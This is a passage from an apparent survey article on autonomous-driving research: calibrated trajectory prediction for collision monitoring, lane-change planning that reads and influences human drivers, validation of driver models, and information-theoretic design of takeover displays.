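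They trained the network on driving in Singapore and calibrated the system on 35,220 examples, aiming for 95% coverage. To test it as a safety monitor, they altered some recorded drives so that the automated car's plan led to a collision. The coverage and false alarm percentages below are for Singapore.

| Predicted region | Coverage | False alarms | Missed collisions, Singapore | Missed collisions, Boston |
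|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own 99% region | 54.8 | 1.2 | 33.3 | 51.9 |
| FORCE-OPT | 90.0 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 13.0 |
| Worst-case reachable set | 99.5 | 43.7 | 0 | 0 |

The network was badly overconfident. Its nominal 99% region contained barely half of the real paths, and FORCE-OPT had to make the ellipses more than five times as wide at the last of six time steps. The worst-case set flagged every collision but also 44% of safe situations, which supports the 2017 argument against using such sets in ordinary traffic. FORCE-OPT's results fell between the two, and its coverage was still below the 95% target, possibly because Chakraborty and colleagues calibrated each time step separately, which gives a path six chances to leave the region. The rates of missed collisions are rough because, judging by the percentages, there were only 33 staged collisions in Singapore and 54 in Boston.

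Holding data back for calibration leaves less for drawing the region. Lützow, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction*, avoid the split by calculating how much coverage the fitting itself costs. If a region has $n_q$ adjustable numbers and the researchers discard $r$ of their $n$ examples by a set procedure, the expected share of misses is at most

$$\frac{n_q + r}{n+1}$$

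This formula may explain why the 2017 sets did worse on new paths. A strip with 20 time steps has 40 adjustable numbers, two edges at each step. If it is fitted to 1,000 paths and none are discarded, it should miss at most about 4% of new paths on average. With 100 paths, the limit is about 40%. Ten drivers made the 1,000 lane changes, so a model of one driver would have had roughly 100 paths. The guarantee doesn't cover the 2017 program when it discards paths, because the program searches for the best combination to discard instead of following the procedure that Lützow and colleagues require.

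Their experiments also show that a region can be larger than necessary when it assumes one typical behavior. When they predicted the position of a simulated vehicle at an intersection three seconds ahead, the errors formed three clusters. With the same calibration method, three ellipses took up about 40% of the area of a single one, and both versions met the 95% target in all 500 runs.

### What a coverage guarantee leaves open

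A coverage guarantee does not limit the size of the predicted region. In *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025) calibrated eight-second predictions separately for different kinds of driving, using recorded drives from the nuPlan dataset. For lane changes, raising the coverage target from 80% to 95% increased the average region from 69 to 657 square meters, the area of about 180 meters of a single lane. At the 95% target, the regions covered 93.7% of lane changes, compared with 99.0% of normal driving, even though the lane-change regions were larger.

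Calibration came closer to its target on highways in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026), where coverage after conformal calibration closely matched the intended 95%. The regions still grew for predictions further into the future.

The usual guarantee is also an average over many possible calibration datasets, and a car maker has only one. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests this on real driving data with 1,000 random splits. Standard conformal prediction reached its 90% coverage target on average, but it failed a stricter requirement that at least 90% of individual calibration datasets produce a region with that coverage. Methods designed for the stricter requirement met it.

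Even the stricter guarantee applies only to new paths like those in the calibration data. It does not hold if a system is calibrated on straight driving and used on turns, or calibrated in Singapore and used in Boston, where FORCE-OPT missed a larger share of the staged collisions. Chakraborty and colleagues added a check that compares each prediction with what the other car then does. If the predictions start to fail, the system switches to a more cautious reachable set. One version of the check reduced missed collisions in Boston from 13.0% to 3.7% but raised false alarms from 5.2% to 9.9%.

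An automated car's own actions can also cause such a mismatch. If it moves toward a gap, the driver behind may brake or close the gap, and recordings of that driver in undisturbed traffic may not include either response. FORCE-OPT calculates a separate region for each nearby car, and its developers list predicting several cars' interdependent movements as an open problem. HCA Lab lists a 2024 paper that Driggs-Campbell and Dong co-wrote on a related problem, "interaction-aware" conformal prediction for robots moving through crowds.

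## Planning lane changes that other drivers can read and trust

Drivers near an automated car need to be able to tell what it is about to do, even if the car can already predict their behavior. Driggs-Campbell and Bajcsy addressed this problem in *Communicating Intent on the Road Through Human-Inspired Control Schemes*, presented at the robotics conference IROS in 2016. As the title suggests, they looked to human driving for ways to make an automated car's intentions clear.

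Their 2015 experiment had already shown one possible cue, the slight drift toward the next lane while a driver prepares to change. An automated car that stays exactly centered in its lane until it changes lanes doesn't give this cue. If it copied the drift, other drivers might have a second or two to react.

### Putting a driver model into the planner

In *Integrating Intuitive Driver Models in Autonomous Planning for Interactive Maneuvers*, Driggs-Campbell, Govindarajan and Bajcsy (2017) used driver models to plan maneuvers whose outcome depends on how other drivers respond. *Tools for Trustworthy Autonomy* lists this kind of planning as an application of the empirical reachable set.

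A planner usually chooses the car's inputs by minimizing a cost, such as lost time or harsh steering, within certain constraints:

$$\min_{u}\ \sum_k c(x_k, u_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), \quad x_k \notin O_k$$

Here $c$ is the cost at each step and $O_k$ is the set of positions that would bring the car too close to another vehicle at step $k$. The driver model determines how large $O_k$ is.

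Suppose an automated car wants to move in front of a car 20 meters behind it in the next lane, with both traveling at the same speed. If the planner allows for the other driver accelerating at 3 meters per second squared for three seconds, the gap could shrink by 13.5 meters, to 6.5. If it instead allows for only 1 meter per second squared, because recorded drivers in that situation hardly ever exceed that, the gap could shrink by 4.5 meters, to 15.5. A planner that requires a 10-meter gap would reject the lane change in the first case and make it in the second.

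Recorded paths could also limit the automated car's own movement. A further constraint could keep its path inside the set of human lane changes, so that the planner could not pick an efficient but strange maneuver that no recorded driver had made.

The thesis abstract reports "improved interaction, predictability, and trustworthiness" in the simulator studies, and the GRASP Lab abstract reports similar gains. Both abstracts cover the work as a whole and omit the number of participants, the comparison planner and the size of the improvement in lane changes. This makes the claims harder to evaluate than the prediction results, for which Driggs-Campbell and colleagues published accuracy and precision at every setting.

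How good a planner looks could depend heavily on which model it is compared with. In *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models* (2024), people in networked driving simulators judged whether a car cutting in had a human driver. They identified the real human correctly 75% of the time. A model based on game theory and a "pre-optimized" driver model both scored 62.5%, while a rule-based model scored only 12.5%, so almost any planner would look good beside it. All four figures are multiples of one eighth, so there may have been only eight participants, in which case the human and the two better models differed by one person's judgment.

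### Planning the other driver's response

A set of likely paths doesn't show how a driver will respond to a move the planner is considering. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues built their method around that response in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016). They argue that cars which predict other drivers' paths and then keep out of the way tend to be defensive and hard to understand.

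As Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, sets it out, the scene changes with the actions of both cars:

$$x^{t+1} = f(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t)$$

where $u_R$ is the automated car's input and $u_H$ is the human's. The method treats the human as someone who picks the actions with the highest reward, and writes that reward as

$$r_H(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t) = w^\top \phi(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t)$$

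The list $\phi$ contains measurable features of the situation, such as speed or distance to another car, and $w$ gives the weight drivers attach to each. Sadigh and colleagues learned the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that would make people's observed actions the best choice.

With $R_H$ and $R_R$ as the total rewards of the human and the automated car over the planning period, the planner solves one problem inside another:

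$$u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x, u_R, u_H), \qquad u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x, u_R, u_H^*(u_R)\big)$$

The planner computes the driver's best response to each plan, then chooses the plan with the best outcome given that response. If braking lowers a driver's score by 2 points and a near-collision lowers it by 10, the driver's best response to a car merging just ahead is to brake. The planner can therefore merge ahead, whereas a planner that predicted the driver would hold a steady speed would merge behind.

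Sadigh and colleagues show their car doing this. They also show it backing up at a four-way stop to prompt the human to go first. Human drivers seldom reverse at a stop sign, so a movement can communicate well without being human-like. In other examples, the car gets a driver to slow down, speed up or change lanes.

Both methods can fail when the other driver does something unexpected. A driver modeled as a reward maximizer always notices the merging car and brakes, but a real driver may be looking at a phone. An empirical set allows for variation among drivers, but not for responses missing from its recordings. Driggs-Campbell later also worked on influence, co-authoring *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2023).

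### Clear but aggressive

Lee and colleagues (2023) tested whether movement is a good way for an automated car to announce a lane change. In ordinary traffic, human drivers use turn signals only 44% of the time. Most of the sequences they use to show their intent begin with either the signal or a sideways movement.

For *Coming In!* (2023), 14 people sat in the driver's seat of a car in virtual reality. Each experienced five scenarios, including a control, that varied how an automated car communicated its lane change. Sideways movement made the car's intention clear, but participants also found it aggressive.

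This result challenges the idea that people will trust a car they can predict. A car that edges toward the next lane is easy to read partly because it seems to be claiming the space. The study was small, and its participants knew that no car could hit them. A slight drift like the one in the 2015 data may also seem less pushy than a movement large enough to notice at once. Still, the result means researchers have to measure clarity and trust separately.

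In *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models*, participants judged how human cars seemed when cutting in. The pattern of sideways speed was crucial. The maneuver seemed less human when it started with a sudden, large change in steering or when the car slowed down while crossing the lane marking, both of which a planner could avoid.

However, passengers may not want human-like driving. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018), people in a driving simulator preferred an automated car that drove more defensively than they did. The simulator had no motion feedback, which may have affected their sense of speed. If the preference holds on the road, a planner that copies an owner's lane changes could be too assertive for that owner, and perhaps for the driver behind.

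An automated car could instead show its plans on an external display. Li, He and Chen (2025) studied whether drivers yield to a car that displays its intention to cut in. Earlier research on such displays mostly concerned pedestrians.

When changing lanes, announcing a plan may matter less than listening to the other driver. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) models lane changes as two-way communication and tests how well the model reproduces human driving when one part is removed at a time. The errors were largest without the reward for inquiry, or finding out about the other driver. Listening also mattered more than expression in both required and optional lane changes. In optional ones, removing expression may even have improved the model. If human drivers work this way, an automated car that drifts toward a gap should then check whether the driver behind is making room.

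### Validating the model inside the planner

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink raised a more basic objection in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021). An interaction-aware controller predicts how human drivers will respond to an automated car's actions. Its developers usually demonstrate it in a simple simulation and rarely check whether its driver model predicts how real people drive, so the controller may work only in that simulation.

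Siebinga and colleagues propose testing driver models against recordings of real traffic at two levels. Tactical behavior is the choice of maneuver, such as changing lanes or following the car ahead. Operational behavior is how the driver carries it out, including the safety margins. A model could be right that a driver will brake for a merging car but wrong about the gap the driver will leave. The researchers applied their procedure to a model from an existing controller and found that the model did not generalize. It came from inverse reinforcement learning, the technique Sadigh and colleagues used.

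In a doctoral thesis, Siebinga (2024) also criticizes models in which other drivers only respond to the automated car. A one-way model is reasonable for a driver following another car, because the car in front seldom adjusts to the one behind, but in a merge each driver affects the other. Siebinga therefore studied merging in a coupled simulator, where two people drive in the same scene.

The Berkeley experiments address part of this criticism. Driggs-Campbell and her colleagues tested predictions at both levels on new human driving, using mode classifiers to predict the tactical choice and empirical sets to predict how drivers carried it out. But all the driving took place in a simulator, and Siebinga and colleagues ask for data from real roads.

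Asking people whether an automated car seems predictable evaluates the car's behavior but doesn't test the driver model behind it. People might trust a very cautious car even if its driver model is poor, or find a car pushy even if its model is accurate. A more direct test would be to record what nearby drivers do once the automated car starts to change lanes and compare that with the planner's predictions.

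### Telling a driver why the car is handing back control

The third part of the thesis concerns the person inside the car. Some automated cars let the driver stop paying attention but hand back control when they reach their limits. In *Towards trustworthy automation*, Rezvani, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2016) tested what such a car should display. They distinguished internal awareness, the car's confidence in its own ability, from external awareness, its knowledge of unusual things on the road.

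Ten licensed drivers aged 18 to 61 used the Berkeley motion simulator. In each trial, the car drove itself at 15 meters per second for three to five minutes while the participant watched videos on a tablet. The car then gave a five-second warning and handed over control. There were three kinds of handover: a routine one with no danger, one caused by a fixed obstacle such as construction, and one caused by a moving hazard such as a swerving car. If there was an obstacle, the driver gained control when it was two seconds, or about 30 meters, away.

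Each participant completed 30 trials, two of each kind of handover with each of five displays. Every display showed the car's speed, who was in control and a countdown with beeps.

| Display | Additional information | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 5 |
| Internal confidence | A smiling, neutral or frowning face | 4 |
| External, general | A generic hazard symbol near the problem | 2 |
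| External, detailed | A symbol for the specific hazard | 1 |
| Complete | The face and the specific symbol | 3 |

Rezvani and colleagues used participants' head and eye movements to measure how long they took to find the reason for the handover. Participants found it fastest with the detailed hazard display. In routine handovers and those with fixed obstacles, this display also kept drivers closest to the path of an expert who had been driving all along. For moving hazards, the researchers considered braking and throttle more informative than the path, since a driver may have to swerve to stay safe. Drivers used both pedals less with either hazard display than with the confidence face.

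The team had expected the face to help, but they concluded that it had an adverse effect, probably because a car expressing doubt makes people uneasy. Their ranking, however, places the face display above the baseline. A frown may also be unhelpful because it indicates that something is wrong but not what or where.

Adding the face to the detailed hazard display lengthened the search slightly. Rezvani and colleagues suspected that clutter was the cause, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of clutter from that of the face itself. A display with the hazard symbol and a neutral extra item would have helped distinguish the two.

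Trust closely tracked participants' belief that the car was aware of its surroundings, with an $R^2$ of 0.967. This figure overstates how well one answer predicts the other because it comes from averaged scores, which hide differences between individuals. Participants also spent more of their time watching videos when they had displays they trusted more. The researchers took this as further evidence of trust, but it could be dangerous on a real road. The experiment assumed that the car could always recognize its own limits, so it did not test what happens when a trusted display misses a hazard. Rezvani and colleagues call the work a pilot study, and ten people are too few to settle small differences between displays.

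### The trade-off between information and performance

The mixed result for the complete display suggests that a screen can show too much. In *Optimizing interaction between humans and autonomy via information constraints on interface design* (2017), Rezvani, Driggs-Campbell and Bajcsy treated the display as a communication channel and measured how much it reduces uncertainty about the car and driver as a system. They looked for the most informative display that is also brief and useful.

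Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy. If $X$ is the thing the driver doesn't know and each possibility $x$ has probability $p(x)$, then

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x), \qquad I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

where $Y$ is what the display shows, $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains after the driver sees it, and $I(X;Y)$ is the information gained, in bits. The three kinds of handover in the 2016 study were equally common, so a driver with no explanation faced $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, of uncertainty about which one was happening. A generic hazard symbol separates the routine handovers from the other two kinds, which provides 0.92 bits. A specific symbol settles the matter and provides all 1.58.

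As displays carried more information, Rezvani, Driggs-Campbell and Bajcsy found an "approximately quadratic" relationship with performance. It appeared in drivers' awareness of the situation, in their driving and in their trust. *Tools for Trustworthy Autonomy* describes the trade-off as "strongly concave". The two descriptions agree if the quadratic curve is an upside-down parabola:

$$P(I) = a + bI - cI^2, \qquad c > 0$$

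Here $P$ is performance, $I$ is the amount of information, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants that researchers fit to the data. A smooth curve is strongly concave if its second derivative is always at or below some fixed negative number. This parabola's second derivative is $-2c$ everywhere, so each additional bit helps less than the one before by a constant amount, and beyond $I = b/(2c)$ more information lowers performance.

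With invented values of $a = 50$, $b = 20$ and $c = 5$, performance is 50 with no information, 65 with one bit and 70 with two, then falls to 65 with three and 50 with four. A designer with this curve would stop at two bits. With ordinary diminishing returns, each bit would help less but never hurt, so the designer would keep adding information as long as it fit on the screen.

The curve makes interface design a problem that a computer can solve, but it depends on treating information as a single quantity. The confidence face and the hazard symbols both carry information, yet drivers did worse with the face. Counting bits cannot explain that difference unless the calculation also includes how useful each item is, which is presumably why the 2017 method includes a utility requirement. Establishing the curve's shape also requires testing many displays, because a parabola can be fitted exactly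 to any three points at different amounts of information.

In her thesis, Driggs-Campbell measured the trade-off for a fixed semi-autonomous system. If a car hands back control more often, or gives ten seconds' warning instead of five, the best display may fall at a different point on the trade-off curve, or the curve itself may be different.
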